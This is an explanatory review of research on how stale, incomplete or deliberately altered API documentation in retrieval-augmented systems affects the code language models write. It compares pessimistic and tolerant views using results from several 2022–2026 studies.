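# How wrong documentation affects code written by retrieval-augmented language models

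## How models use retrieved documentation, and how experiments vary its accuracy

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model information that it did not learn in training. Before the model answers, a program searches a store of documents, called the knowledge base, for those relevant to the request and adds them to the model's prompt. When the request is for code, the documents often describe a software library's API (application programming interface), the set of functions the library offers, with their names, parameters and behaviour. Such documentation goes out of date as the software changes, and some of it was wrong from the start. Researchers have therefore begun to alter the documents deliberately and measure how this affects the code.

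### From request to code

*DocPrompting* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method to code documentation. Models at the time could use only the functions in their training data, while new libraries appeared constantly. Human programmers look up unfamiliar functions in the manual, and Zhou and colleagues built a system that does the same.

Suppose a user asks for code that writes a table to a file without its column names. The retriever, which ranks documents, computes a similarity score between the request and every document in the knowledge base. Some retrievers score by shared words, usually with the BM25 formula. Others convert each text into a long list of numbers and measure how close the lists are. The retriever returns the k highest-scoring documents (the "top k"), where k is commonly five or ten. A program combines these documents and the request into one prompt, and the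 model generates code from it.

Zhou and colleagues write the process as a product of two probabilities. With n for the request, D for the knowledge base, R for the retrieved documents and c for the code:

P(c | D, n) ≈ P(c | R, n) × P(R | D, n)

The second factor belongs to the retriever and the first to the model. Neither contains a term for whether the documents are true.

Zhou and colleagues tested Python code generation on questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, split so that every test question needed at least one function absent from the training examples. CodeT5, a small code model, produced 9% of the unseen functions on its own, 18% with ten retrieved documents, and 64% with the right documents. Codex, an OpenAI model, gained almost nothing from the retrieved documents, perhaps because its training data already included the test functions, but it also improved considerably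 with the right ones. A team using this method can add a new library's manual to the knowledge base without retraining, but anything added, including errors, can reach the prompt.

### What an API document contains, and why a model needs one

*When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides an API document into a description, a parameter list and example code. For `ivy.add`, which adds two arrays in the machine-learning library Ivy, the description gives the signature (the line with the function's name and parameters) and a few sentences on what the function does. The parameter list explains each input and the output, with types and default values. The example code creates an array `x` holding 1, 2, 3 and an array `y` holding 4, 5, 6, then calls `ivy.add(x, y)`. Chen and colleagues turned such examples into tests by removing the line with the call and asking a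 model to restore it, given the lines before it and the expected output, `ivy.array([5, 7, 9])`.

A model needs the document when it has no parametric knowledge (knowledge learned in training) of the function. It cannot have learned functions released or changed after its training cutoff date. Training data also contains few examples of rare libraries and usually none of a company's private code. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of rarity with four fairly small models. Without documents, the models solved on average 56% of tasks on Pandas, a data-analysis library that appears in more than five million code files on GitHub. On four libraries that each appear in fewer than 100,000 files, the averages ranged from 18% to 41%.

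### Relevance and accuracy

"Retrieval quality" can mean relevance, which is whether a document concerns the task, or accuracy, which is whether its content is true. A document can have one without the other. Suppose a delivery company has a private library with a function `ship_cost`, which takes a weight in kilograms and an optional setting, `express`, and returns a price. A programmer asks for the price of sending a 3 kg parcel by express.

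| Document retrieved | Its content | Code a model would probably write | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | `ship_cost(weight_kg, express=False)` | `ship_cost(3, express=True)` | Correct price |
| Off-topic | `track(parcel_id)`, for finding a parcel | `get_price(3, "express")` | Error: no such function |
| Stale | `ship_cost(weight_kg, speed="normal")`, from last year's version | `ship_cost(3, speed="express")` | Error: no parameter `speed` |
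| False | `ship_cost(weight_lb, express=False)`, with the weight in pounds | `ship_cost(6.6, express=True)` | Runs, but the price is too high |

Unlike the tracking document, which is accurate but irrelevant, the stale and false documents are relevant but wrong. A better retriever offers little protection against them, because they share nearly all their words with the correct document and so score about as high. The false document is the hardest to detect because a wrong unit produces a plausible number, whereas Python raises an error for an unknown function or parameter as soon as the code runs.

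A retriever can return irrelevant documents even when every document in the store is correct. The request for a table without column names is a real case from Zhou and colleagues. Their retriever found the document for `to_csv`, the right function, but also the one for the related function `read_csv`. The model called `to_csv` but passed it `skiprows=1`, a parameter of `read_csv`, instead of `header=False`.

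### Setting accuracy as a variable

To isolate the effect of inaccuracy, an experimenter has to vary the accuracy of the documents while keeping the tasks, the model and the retriever the same. Accuracy is then the "manipulated variable", the term used in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (Weng, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Textbooks call it the independent variable, and often call the things held constant control variables.

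Most experiments draw on the same small set of conditions.

| Condition | What the model receives | What a comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | The request alone | The starting point: what parametric knowledge can do |
| Correct target document | The accurate document for the function needed | Against no documents: the most that documentation can add |
| Ordinary retrieval | The top k from an accurate knowledge base | Against the target document: the cost of an imperfect retriever |
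| Corrupted documents | Relevant documents with known errors put in | Against the same documents without the errors: the harm the errors do |
| Right and wrong mixed | Accurate and wrong documents together | Against wrong documents alone: whether correct evidence rescues the answer |

Chen and colleagues tested four models with accurate documentation for Ibis, a library that gives access to various databases. On average, the models passed 19% of tasks with no documents, 57% with the top five retrieved documents and 74% with the target document alone. The target document thus raised the pass rate by 55 percentage points, but imperfect retrieval reduced that gain by 17 points. The 74% figure is a generous upper limit, because each document still contained the example from which Chen and colleagues had made the task.

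These percentages are pass rates, meaning the share of tasks on which the generated code meets the study's test of correctness. Chen and colleagues ran the code and compared its output with the expected output. Weng and colleagues instead checked the text of the code, counting a pass if the function call matched the current signature and did not match the old one. Because the tests differ, pass rates can't be compared directly between studies, but differences between conditions within one study are meaningful. The retriever is measured separately by Recall@k, the share of tasks for which the right document is among the top k results.

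For the harm that errors do, Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, use a subtraction:

accuracy loss = accuracy with clean documents − accuracy with corrupted documents

Their benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, not coding tasks, but the same calculation applies to code. One model with 8 billion parameters answered 42.3% of the questions correctly with no documents, 98.6% with clean documents, and 27% with documents in which a plausible wrong answer had replaced the right one. Replacing the answers therefore lowered accuracy by 71.6 points. An empty knowledge base would have caused 56.3 points of that loss, because the model would no longer have had the correct information. The remaining 15.3 points are the net loss from misleading the model, measured against its accuracy with no documents.

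This split is possible only because of the no-retrieval baseline, the 42.3% scored with no documents supplied. Without it, a reader might attribute all 71.6 points to the false content. The 98.6% is also inflated, because Yang and colleagues wrote the clean documents from the test questions and included the answers. The distinction matters to anyone deciding what to do about a doubtful knowledge base. Leaving wrong documents in does little harm if they merely fail to help, but if they mislead the model, switching retrieval off would improve results.

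The baseline without documents can also show whether wrong documentation changes the kind of error a model makes. Weng and colleagues took 17 functions from five Python projects, each with a signature that had recently changed, and gave models the old version, the current one, both or neither, without marking which was which. Qwen2.5-Coder, a code model with 7 billion parameters, wrote calls that fitted the obsolete signature in 15 of 17 cases when it saw only the old version. With no documents it wrote no such calls, yet only one completion in 17 passed. The pass rates in these two conditions were about equally low, so counting passes alone would not have shown that the old documents led the model to use the obsolete signature.

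Each model also needs its own baseline. Hellin, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration*, had two models write Python to answer questions about digital plans of buildings. Access to documentation raised the weaker model's score by 4.9 percentage points and made no significant difference to the stronger one's. If an experimenter corrupted the stronger model's documents, any large drop in its score would have to come from the errors misleading it, because it had almost no help to lose.

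Researchers have obtained wrong documents in different ways. Weng and colleagues used real outdated code from each project's history, but ended up with only 17 cases. Yang and colleagues had a language model write twelve corrupted versions of every document, which gave them a knowledge base of 182,546 documents. Because a single model wrote the errors, they may reflect patterns specific to that model. Some of the corrupted versions state falsehoods, while others only replace useful content with filler on the same topic, so a model can still rely on what it learned in training. Chen and colleagues altered API documents in seven ways. Three of these delete one part of the document, which leaves it incomplete but not wrong. The other four change the function's name or add or rename parameters.

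"Mixed" conditions differ just as much. Weng and colleagues supplied one current and one stale snippet and tested both orders. Yang and colleagues used a knowledge base in which corrupted documents outnumbered clean ones twelve to one, and corrupted documents made up about 79% of what the retriever returned. A model that writes correct code with the first mixture may well fail with the second.

### Where wrong documents come from

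Documentation becomes outdated as developers rename functions and add or remove arguments, and Weng and colleagues note that a cache or search index may keep returning the older text. Instruction files, the project notes that coding agents load before they start work, can also become outdated. Yang and colleagues also attribute errors to data-entry mistakes, conflicting versions of one document, misread characters in scanned pages and old content that nobody removed. Some false documents are planted by attackers. Language models are a newer source of error, both in documents they edit and in those they write.

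Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much models damage documents when editing them. They assembled 310 work environments in 52 professional fields, from accounting to crystallography, each with real documents and five to ten editing tasks. Every task could be reversed, so a model that made no errors would restore the original. For example, a model might split a ledger into one file per expense category and then, in a fresh session, merge the files back in date order. They chained ten such round trips, 20 edits in all, and scored how much of the content survived. Each field had its own comparison program, so changes in layout or units did not lower the score.

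On average across 19 models, half of the content was missing or wrong by the end. The best three (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) lost about 25%. Around 80% of the damage came from occasional round trips that lowered the score by ten points or more. Other round trips were nearly perfect, so a spot check after one or two edits could easily find no errors. Longer documents and irrelevant files in the prompt increased the damage. When four models were given tools for running code and handling files, their scores fell by a further six points on average.

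The weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the strongest mostly altered it. Alteration is worse for a knowledge base because it can mislead, while deletion only removes useful information. Files generally degraded, but 17 of the 19 models handled Python files without loss. Laban and colleagues report poorer results on prose, so API documentation, which mixes prose with code, probably degrades at a rate somewhere between the two. They did not generate code from the damaged files.

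*Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a later Microsoft commentary by the same researchers, puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34% and for Python at under 1% on average. The researchers call the benchmark a stress test and note that production systems can limit the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. Models are also improving fast on this measure. A November 2024 version of GPT 4o preserved 15% of the content, and GPT 5.4, from March 2026, preserved 72%.

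Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Text May Harm Your Retrieval!*, simulated a knowledge base that slowly fills with machine-written text. It initially contained only human writing. In each of ten rounds, three small models used retrieved passages to answer 200 questions from each of four general-knowledge question sets. The models then generated fresh answers and rewritten passages, which were added to the knowledge base for the next round.

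By the tenth round, the human-written share of the top 20 results had dropped from 100% to 16%, partly because retrievers tend to rank machine-written text above human text. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell much less, from 64.4% to 60.4%, which suggests that most of the machine-written passages were still right. In the second round, the new text slightly increased the chance that the top five passages contained the answer.

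Whether a person or a machine wrote a passage is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy, and filtering on that basis can make answers worse. An off-the-shelf detector of machine-written text wrongly removed about 7% of the human passages, and by the tenth round answers scored 59.5%, slightly worse than with no filter. With a detector that Huang and colleagues trained on mixtures of human and machine-written text, answers scored 63.4%.

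## The view that generated code follows the retrieved documents, right or wrong

Researchers disagree about how much harm a wrong document in the prompt does. The most pessimistic view is that the model uses the document as evidence about the software and writes code to match, so an error in the document leads to the same error in the code.

The case for this view is that retrieved documentation for a changed library is useful only if it overrides what the model learned in training. A model that follows a correct document over its training will probably follow a wrong one too, because the two can look alike. In the delivery company's library, last year's page for `ship_cost` looks as official as this year's. A more capable model might not do better, since it would follow the old page more exactly.

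If this view is right, mistakes in the code should match mistakes in the documents. They should also be most common where the model has no parametric knowledge that conflicts with the document.

### Old and new versions of 17 functions

Weng and colleagues tested this view most directly by giving models the old version of a changed function, the current version, both or neither. The 17 functions came from Click, Flask, HTTPX, Requests and Rich, and 13 of the changes involved a single argument.

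One example is `_nullpager`, a function that prints plain text in Click, a toolkit for command-line programs. The old version took three arguments: `stream` (where to print), `generator` (the text) and `color` (whether to keep colour codes). The new version takes only `stream` and `color`. The prompt gave the first line of an unfinished function, `invoke_target(stream, color, generator)`, and asked the model to complete it by calling the helper function in the retrieved context. In the outdated-only condition, that context was the old code of `_nullpager`. The correct call was `_nullpager(stream, color)`, but both models used the old three-argument signature, which fails in the new version.

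The models were Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-4.1-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 17, in which each model wrote an outdated call.

| Code in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 0 | 0 |
| Outdated version only | 15 | 13 |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Both, current first | 4 | 5 |
| Both, outdated first | 4 | 5 |

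With the current code alone, Qwen passed all 17 tasks and GPT-4.1-mini passed 15. With the outdated code alone, Qwen passed none and GPT-4.1-mini passed one. With no code, each model passed one task, and their failures matched neither the current nor the outdated signature.

The form of the errors also suggests that they came from the snippets. Of the 28 outdated calls in the outdated-only condition, 22 left out an argument that the new version had added, and five kept an argument that it had dropped. In the remaining case, Qwen wrote its own copy of the old helper and called that.

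Judged by pass rate alone, retrieval would help Qwen until about 94% of requests brought back outdated code (the break-even share). But outdated documents also lead different models to make the same error, which pass rates don't measure. Both models failed on 12 of the 17 functions. With failure rates this high, two unrelated models would share 11 or 12 failures by chance, though Weng and colleagues read the overlap as substantial agreement about which functions cause trouble. If a second model reads the same outdated document, its agreement is weak evidence that the code is right.

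Only one of the 17 tasks clearly involved a conflict between a document and what the models already knew. Both models could call `Session.get`, a common function in the Requests library, without help. When given the outdated code, Qwen switched to the old call, but GPT-4.1-mini did not. In the other 16 tasks, the models had shown no knowledge of the right answer, so the outdated code had nothing to override.

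### How far the result extends

The sample is tiny, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of outdated calls runs from 66% to 97% for Qwen and from 53% to 90% for GPT-4.1-mini. Still, the difference between outdated and current code in these tasks is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for both models). Weng and colleagues had also dropped two tasks that Qwen failed even with the current code. When they included those tasks, Qwen's rate fell from 15 in 17 to 15 in 19.

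The pass test checked only the text of each call, so it could miss a correct call written in an unusual form. It could also penalise outdated calls that still work. For example, one outdated call passed two arguments to Rich's `chop_cells`, which has three in the new version. Related functions in Rich take an optional `unicode_version` argument. If that is the new third argument, the two-argument call would still run.

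The prompts also told the models to use the retrieved context as project evidence, and the outdated-only condition gave them no second source to check it against, such as the example code in the API documents that Chen and colleagues altered. A human programmer with the same information would probably have written the same call. The experiment therefore shows that models follow a plausible document when they have no contrary evidence, but not that they would follow it despite such evidence. Weng and colleagues call the outdated-only condition an upper bound. They tested only changes to arguments, not functions that a project had renamed, deleted or changed in behaviour.

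Adding the current code removed most of the errors, regardless of which version came first. GPT-4.1-mini failed on the same five functions in both orders. Qwen failed on four functions in each order, two of which were the same. Weng and colleagues conclude that whether the retriever finds the current version matters more than where that version ranks.

That may overstate the models' ability. Nothing in the prompt marked either version as newer, so a model choosing at random would have written about eight outdated calls. But the unfinished function may have provided a hint. For `_nullpager`, only the outdated call uses all three available arguments, and Qwen chose it in both orders. Most of the other changes seem to have added arguments, so if the unfinished functions followed the same pattern, a model that tended to use every available argument would usually have written the current version.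 In an ordinary file without such a hint, the current code might correct fewer answers.

### When the task names the version

Weng and colleagues hid the target version because the tasks in their earlier pilots often named the intended library, function or version. Strong models then followed the task and treated conflicting snippets as optional. Such prompts test whether a model can ignore a document when the instructions already point to the answer. To measure reliance on the document itself, the researchers had to remove every other clue to the right version.

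After a first full run, the researchers discovered that the labels on the snippets revealed which were current, so they switched to neutral labels and ran everything again. The total for outdated snippets alone stayed at 28 of 34 completions, but an apparent 17.6-percentage-point effect of snippet order on GPT-4.1-mini disappeared.

The pilots qualify the pessimistic view, although the paper gives no figures for them. A programmer who names the version of a well-known library may get correct code even if the retrieved page is outdated. Naming the version would probably help much less with a private function that changed last week, because the new signature is not in the model's training data and a version number does not supply it.

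An experiment with newer models supports this distinction, although it uses questions about the news, not code. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models a passage containing a planted false answer. The basic prompt let them use both the passage and their own knowledge, and told them to give the answer they believed correct if the two conflicted. GPT-5.1 gave the planted answer 42.7% of the time for events before its training cutoff and 92.0% of the time for later events. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 82.1% and 94.1%. The newer model was much better at rejecting false passages about events it could have learned about in training, but almost no better for later events. A function that changed after training resembles those later events.

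The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Lai and Huang told GPT-5.1 to check the passage's reliability but to answer from the passage or abstain, its rate on the earlier events rose from 42.7% to 74.8%. Most of the new errors replaced answers that had been correct. A different prompt, which warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge, restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the lost answers, depending on the model, and changed accuracy on true passages by less than one point. The instruction to treat retrieved code as project evidence may therefore have raised the rates that Weng and colleagues observed, at least for a familiar function like `Session.get`. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) found that current coding agents also tend to follow outdated instruction files, so model size alone does not explain the problem.

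### Evidence or copying

A model might follow a document because it treats the document as evidence, or because it copies nearby text. A warning that a page may be old might influence a model that weighs evidence, but would do little to stop plain copying. Weng and colleagues argue against the copying explanation because current code never led to outdated calls. But blind copying would give the same result, since the current code contains no outdated signature to copy.

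Other work suggests that copying is common. In *Solution or Skeleton?* (2026), models had to write a function in a file where the neighbouring function contained only a placeholder, such as the comment "Your code here". The median model repeated the placeholder's first line in 93% to 98% of tasks, depending on the placeholder, and almost never substituted a different one. When the neighbouring function was complete, the median model left its own function unfinished in only 3% of tasks.

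The surrounding code can also influence a model even when it contains nothing to copy. In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) took real functions that called either an outdated library function or its replacement, such as `torch.lstsq` and `torch.linalg.lstsq` in the machine-learning library PyTorch. They cut each function off just before the call and had seven models continue it. When a model chose one of the two versions, it chose the outdated one 70% to 90% of the time if the original code had used it, and 9% to 18% if the original code had used the replacement.

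For the six open models, Wang and colleagues also calculated the probability of each call. The outdated call was more probable after outdated code, and the replacement was more probable after current code. This suggests that the models had learned both calls and that the preceding lines determined which was more probable. This comparison is a weaker test of the pessimistic view than the 17-function experiment, because outdated code differs from current code in many other ways. Also, only 8% to 24% of completions used either call.

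### Wrong comments beside correct code

Wrong documentation should do less harm if the model can also see the code it describes. Macke and Doyle (2024) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Testing the Effect of Code Documentation on Large Language Model Code Understanding*. They gave the models 164 short Python functions and asked for unit tests, which are small programs that call a function and check its output. A test passes only if the model predicted the output correctly, so the share of tests that pass roughly measures how well the model understood the code.

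Macke and Doyle had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write tests for code without comments, and 44.7% of GPT-3.5's tests and 78.5% of GPT-4's passed. Inserting a comment or description from a different function lowered the pass rates to 22.1% and 68.1%, even though both models could still see the correct code. GPT-4's rate fell less than half as many points as GPT-3.5's. Adding correct descriptions did not significantly change the pass rate, but the resulting tests exercised more of the code.

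Missing documentation probably mattered so little because the code already contained the answer. When a model can't see the code, it depends on the description. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026) reports that complete and accurate descriptions let a model predict a function's output with 12.8% to 24.5% higher accuracy than descriptions written by humans or generated by a simpler automatic method. Retrieval for code is usually closer to this case, since the model sees the documentation page for a library function but not its source.

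The 2024 result is also problematic as support for the pessimistic view because its wrong comments described unrelated functions, whereas an outdated manual page describes the right function but gets a detail wrong. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) tests these two kinds of error separately. Comments about a different problem lowered a model's pass rate by 20.8%, but comments describing a wrong solution to the right problem left it unchanged. Correct comments raised it by 17.2% on average. If the pessimistic view were right, the plausible but wrong comments should have lowered the pass rate too.

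Work on bug fixing gives the view a little more support. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) tested models with comments generated from the faulty code, so the comments described the bug as intended behaviour. These comments did not help and could mislead the models into keeping the bug.

### Ideal and ordinary retrieval

If code follows the documents, its quality should also depend heavily on which documents the retriever returns. *CodeRAG-Bench* (Wang, Asai and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary retrieval with giving the model the right documents for each task. One of its test sets was SWE-bench Lite, which contains 300 real problem reports from software projects. The right documents there were the files that the developers had changed to fix the problem. GPT-4o solved 2.3% of the problems with no documents, 21.7% with the best retriever and 30.7% with the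 right files.

On data-science tasks with popular Python libraries, ordinary retrieval made some models worse. GPT-3.5 solved 43.7% of them with no documents, about 37% with retrieved pages from the official documentation, and 42.9% with the right pages. The retrievers seldom ranked the right pages near the top, so most of the loss probably came from accurate but irrelevant documentation. StarCoder2, a weaker code model, improved from 29.2% to between 33% and 37% with the same retrievers. GPT-3.5 had probably already learned these common libraries, so the extra pages added little new information and could distract it.

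Ke, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All RAGs Are Created Equal*, found a larger gap on 300 programming problems. Models scored 15.2 with no documents, between 25.8 and 38.0 with ordinary retrievers, and 56.0 with ideal context, on a measure that gives harder problems more weight. They conclude that the choice of retriever often matters more than the choice of model. But 84% of the retrieved documents were programming contest solutions and only 1.4% came from API documentation, so the result is mostly about worked examples.

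Code repair was an exception. Ordinary retrieval with BM25 scored 76.5, against 70.0 with the supposedly ideal context and 64.0 with none. About four-fifths of the retrieved documents came from LeetCode, a site of practice problems with solutions. Ke and colleagues had removed documents containing exact copies of the test answers, but other correct solutions to the same problems may have remained. The repaired programs worked more often, but their similarity to the reference repairs fell from 66.3 to 46.4 on a 100-point scale. Ke and colleagues suggest that the retrieved solutions led the models to write the programs differently instead of making small edits. This is the influence the pessimistic view describes, but here the documents were mostly right and the code improved.

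## The view that models tolerate most errors in documentation

On this view, most errors in documentation do little harm because a model seldom has to rely on a single line. An API document gives the important facts more than once. The function's name appears in the signature and again in the example code, which also shows what arguments a call needs. Suppose the page for `ship_cost` still has last year's signature, with `speed` in place of `express`, but its example reads `ship_cost(2, express=True)`. A model that detects the conflict can follow the example. It may also draw on similar libraries in its training data, or find the right name on a neighbouring page.

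This view is compatible with the 17-function experiment, where the models had nothing to check the outdated snippet against. Ordinary documentation contains more information, so an error in one part of a page should do little harm as long as another part is right. Errors should also do the least harm when models use libraries covered in their training data.

Some evidence suggests that one source of information can stand in for another. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) tested seven models on classes from real projects, with and without retrieved examples. Retrieval significantly improved five of the models, by 4.2% to 6.9%, when the docstrings (descriptions that programmers write inside the code) were incomplete, but it significantly improved none when the docstrings were full. That result concerns missing information. *Talking to Itself While Coding* partly supports the same conclusion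 for wrong information, since comments describing a wrong solution left pass rates unchanged.

### Seven ways to alter an API document

Most of the evidence for this view comes from Chen and colleagues. They took 1,017 functions from four less common Python libraries: 330 each from Polars and Ibis, 238 from Ivy and 119 from GeoPandas. For comparison, they added 139 functions from Pandas. The models were GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, and the versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion and 7 billion parameters. With accurate documents, the four models together averaged these pass rates:

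| Library | No documents | Top five retrieved | Target document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polars | 18% | 59% | 75% |
| Ibis | 19% | 57% | 74% |
| GeoPandas | 22% | 63% | 81% |
| Ivy | 41% | 76% | 91% |
| Pandas | 56% | 80% | 91% |

Documentation mattered a great deal, especially for the weaker models. DeepSeek-Coder solved 5% of the Ibis tasks with no documents, 45% with the top five documents and 62% with the target document.

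Chen and colleagues then altered every page in the knowledge base and ran the tasks again. One alteration deleted the description, another the parameter list and a third the example code. Two more changed the function's name, one by adding the prefix `func_` and the other by substituting a synonym. Of the last two, one added an invented parameter and the other renamed the existing ones. They tested each name change twice, once in the text of the page (the description and parameter list) and once in the example code, but changed parameters only in the text.

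The table below shows how much each alteration changed the pass rate with the top five documents, averaged over the four less common libraries.

| Alteration | Qwen 32B | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example code deleted | −58% | −68% | −75% | −67% |
| Parameter list deleted | +3% | 0% | +1% | 0% |
| Description deleted | 0% | +3% | −10% | −7% |
| Prefix on name, in text | −3% | −3% | −8% | −3% |
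| Prefix on name, in example | −5% | −37% | −13% | −37% |
| Synonym for name, in text | −11% | −14% | −12% | −7% |
| Synonym for name, in example | −5% | −3% | −8% | −13% |
| Parameter added, in text | −2% | −6% | −2% | −4% |
| Parameters renamed, in text | −13% | −14% | −10% | −5% |

These are relative changes, so a loss of 14% takes a pass rate of 65% down to 56%. Six of the rows involve false statements, which makes 24 combinations of error and model. The loss was 14% or less in 22 of them.

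The two exceptions are GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Qwen, which each lost 37% when the example code contained the prefixed name. GPT-4o-mini fell from about 65% to about 41%, still above the 30% it averaged with no documents. It lost only 3% when the example contained a synonym instead. Chen and colleagues suggest that models follow the example when its name nearly matches the one in the text, but have no clear preference when the two names look quite different. A model may then use the description to decide which name fits.

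Deleting the parameter list did no harm, perhaps because the list distracts models. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for web services, that models treat retrieved text as guidance and use as many of the listed parameters as possible, even when the task doesn't need them. DeepSeek-Coder made this kind of mistake with an accurate Polars page, adding `min_periods=1` to a call that needed only `quantile` and `window_size`. An invented parameter reduced performance by only 2% to 6%, less than would be expected if models often make this mistake, probably because the example code on the same page left the parameter out.

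### The page for `ivy.add`

The `ivy.add` task, in which the model has to restore the call `ivy.add(x, y)`, shows why so many of these errors were harmless.

| Alteration | Signature on the page | Call in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix, in text | `ivy.func_add(...)` | `ivy.add(x, y)` |
| Prefix, in example | `ivy.add(...)` | `ivy.func_add(x, y)` |
| Parameter added | `ivy.add(x1, x2, /, *, beta, alpha=None, out=None)` | `ivy.add(x, y)` |
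| Parameters renamed | `ivy.add(array1, array2, /, *, scalar=None, output=None)` | `ivy.add(x, y)` |

In three of the four cases, a model that ignores the signature and copies the example passes. Copying fails only when the prefix is in the example, which is the alteration that hurt GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Qwen so much. The larger Qwen lost just 5% from it, so it must usually have taken the name from the text. This is evidence of the cross-checking that the tolerant view predicts, but it comes from only one of the four models.

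The altered signature requires the added parameter, `beta`, because in Python a parameter that follows the asterisk and has no default value must be supplied. The example contradicts this by calling `ivy.add(x, y)` without `beta`. Chen and colleagues suggest that models infer from the example that `beta` is optional.

Renaming does little damage here for a different reason. The slash in the signature means that callers can't pass the first two arguments by name, so it doesn't matter whether the page lists them as `x1` and `x2` or `array1` and `array2`. Only a call that used the name `scalar` or `output` would fail. Python rarely requires callers to name arguments, and Chen and colleagues attribute the losses from renaming to cases where models named them anyway. Part of the apparent tolerance therefore comes from Python, and renaming would do more damage in a library whose functions accept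 arguments only by name.

### How much the example gave away

In all of these experiments, the task was taken from the example on the documentation page, so the knowledge base contained the missing line word for word. A model given a wrong signature could still answer correctly by copying that line, without comparing one part of the page with another.

The example code also helped the BM25 retriever find the right page, because it shared words with the code in each request. After Chen and colleagues deleted the examples, none of the three retrievers they tried ranked the right page in its top five for more than 33% of tasks. These retrieval failures account for much of the drop in pass rates in the first row of the results. When the larger Qwen relied on retrieval, deleting the examples cut its pass rates from 66–82%, depending on the library, to 22–39%. When it was given the right page directly,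 the rates fell only from 79–90% to 56–84%. Example code still mattered more than any other part of the page, but by less than the losses with retrieval suggest.

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues removed the overlap. For 133 functions in Ivy, they gave the models a page whose example differed from the task and produced a different output. Deleting this example raised the pass rates of most models. A correct example of a different use of the function can evidently mislead a model, so it is hard to treat the main results as proof that models check one part of a page against another.

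Ivy may be a special case, however. Its functions mirror those of PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used machine-learning libraries, so a model that recognises the resemblance can work out the call without an example. In the main experiments, deleting examples had hurt performance on Ivy less than on the other three libraries. With an unfamiliar private library, even a mismatched example might be better than none.

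The comparison with Pandas supports the prediction that models cope best with errors about libraries they already know. The prefix in the example code reduced GPT-4o-mini's performance by 37% on the less common libraries but by only 1% on Pandas. For the smaller Qwen, the loss fell from 37% to 20%. Averaged over all nine rows of the table, the models lost 11% to 16% on the less common libraries and 5% to 10% on Pandas. But GPT-4o-mini could already solve 62% of the Pandas tasks with no documents, so it had less need of documentation there. The Pandas results should therefore give little reassurance to a team that uses retrieval because its library is private or new.

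The errors were also mild. An invented name usually produces an error message as soon as the code runs, and a renamed parameter leaves the function's behaviour unchanged. None of the seven alterations changed a default value, the meaning of a result or a unit (as the `ship_cost` page does by giving pounds instead of kilograms). None made the whole page consistently wrong, whereas an outdated page often is, because its signature, description and example all date from the same release.

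### Wrong parameter names without a worked answer

LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRefine*, ran a similar test on a different kind of task, in which GPT-4o had to write a short program that combined several tools, for example to plan a trip, and could run it only once. The documentation gave each tool's name, signature and description. In one condition, they replaced every parameter name in the documentation with a generic one (`arg0`, `arg1` and so on) but left the tools unchanged. In the others, they cut the last 25%, 50% or 75% of each description. They ran every condition ten times.

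The wrong parameter names reduced GPT-4o's success rate from 71% to 60%. That is a relative loss of 16%, close to the 14% GPT-4o-mini lost when Chen and colleagues renamed parameters. LeVine and colleagues regard the generic names as plausible, but `arg0` looks like a placeholder, and a programmer who saw it would probably pass the arguments in order without naming them. A believable wrong name might do more harm.

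Cutting the descriptions did far more damage. Removing the last quarter lowered the success rate to 38%, and removing three quarters lowered it to 35%. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, deleting the whole description had done almost no harm. The description was probably redundant there because the pages still contained the exact call, whereas GPT-4o relied on the descriptions for what each tool did and returned.

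The same study suggests that checking their work does not always protect models from wrong documentation. In the method that LeVine and colleagues propose, the model turns the documentation into a checklist, scores its program against the list, and revises the program before running it. With accurate documentation, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 71% to 83%. With the wrong parameter names, the success rate was 42%, compared with 60% without checking.

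The prompts explain much of this reversal. They told the model to reject any parameter name missing from the documented signature, and generally to reject arguments passed without names. A call that worked because it passed its arguments in order would fail the check, and the model would rewrite it with `arg0=`, which the tool does not accept. A looser checklist might have done less damage, but checking code against a document can't reveal an error in that document. LeVine and colleagues suggest comparing documented signatures with the tools' code before building the checklist, but they did not test this.

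### Practice with the tools themselves

A model can also test the documentation by using the software. In *PREPING*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) had a model practise with a new set of tools before it received any real tasks. The model invents a task from the documentation and attempts it by calling the tools. In a second step, a model judges from the results whether the task was feasible. If it was, the system condenses the attempt into short notes, which the model receives when it works on real tasks.

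A hundred practice tasks raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate from 69.6% to 83.7% on AppWorld, where the model writes code to operate simulated apps, and from 43.7% to 65.2% on the basic part of BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. Choi and colleagues then repeated the practice stage with degraded documentation.

| Documentation during practice | AppWorld | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 83.7% | 65.2% |
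| Parameter descriptions removed | 81.2% | 62.3% |
| Parameter descriptions and constraints removed | 81.0% | 59.3% |
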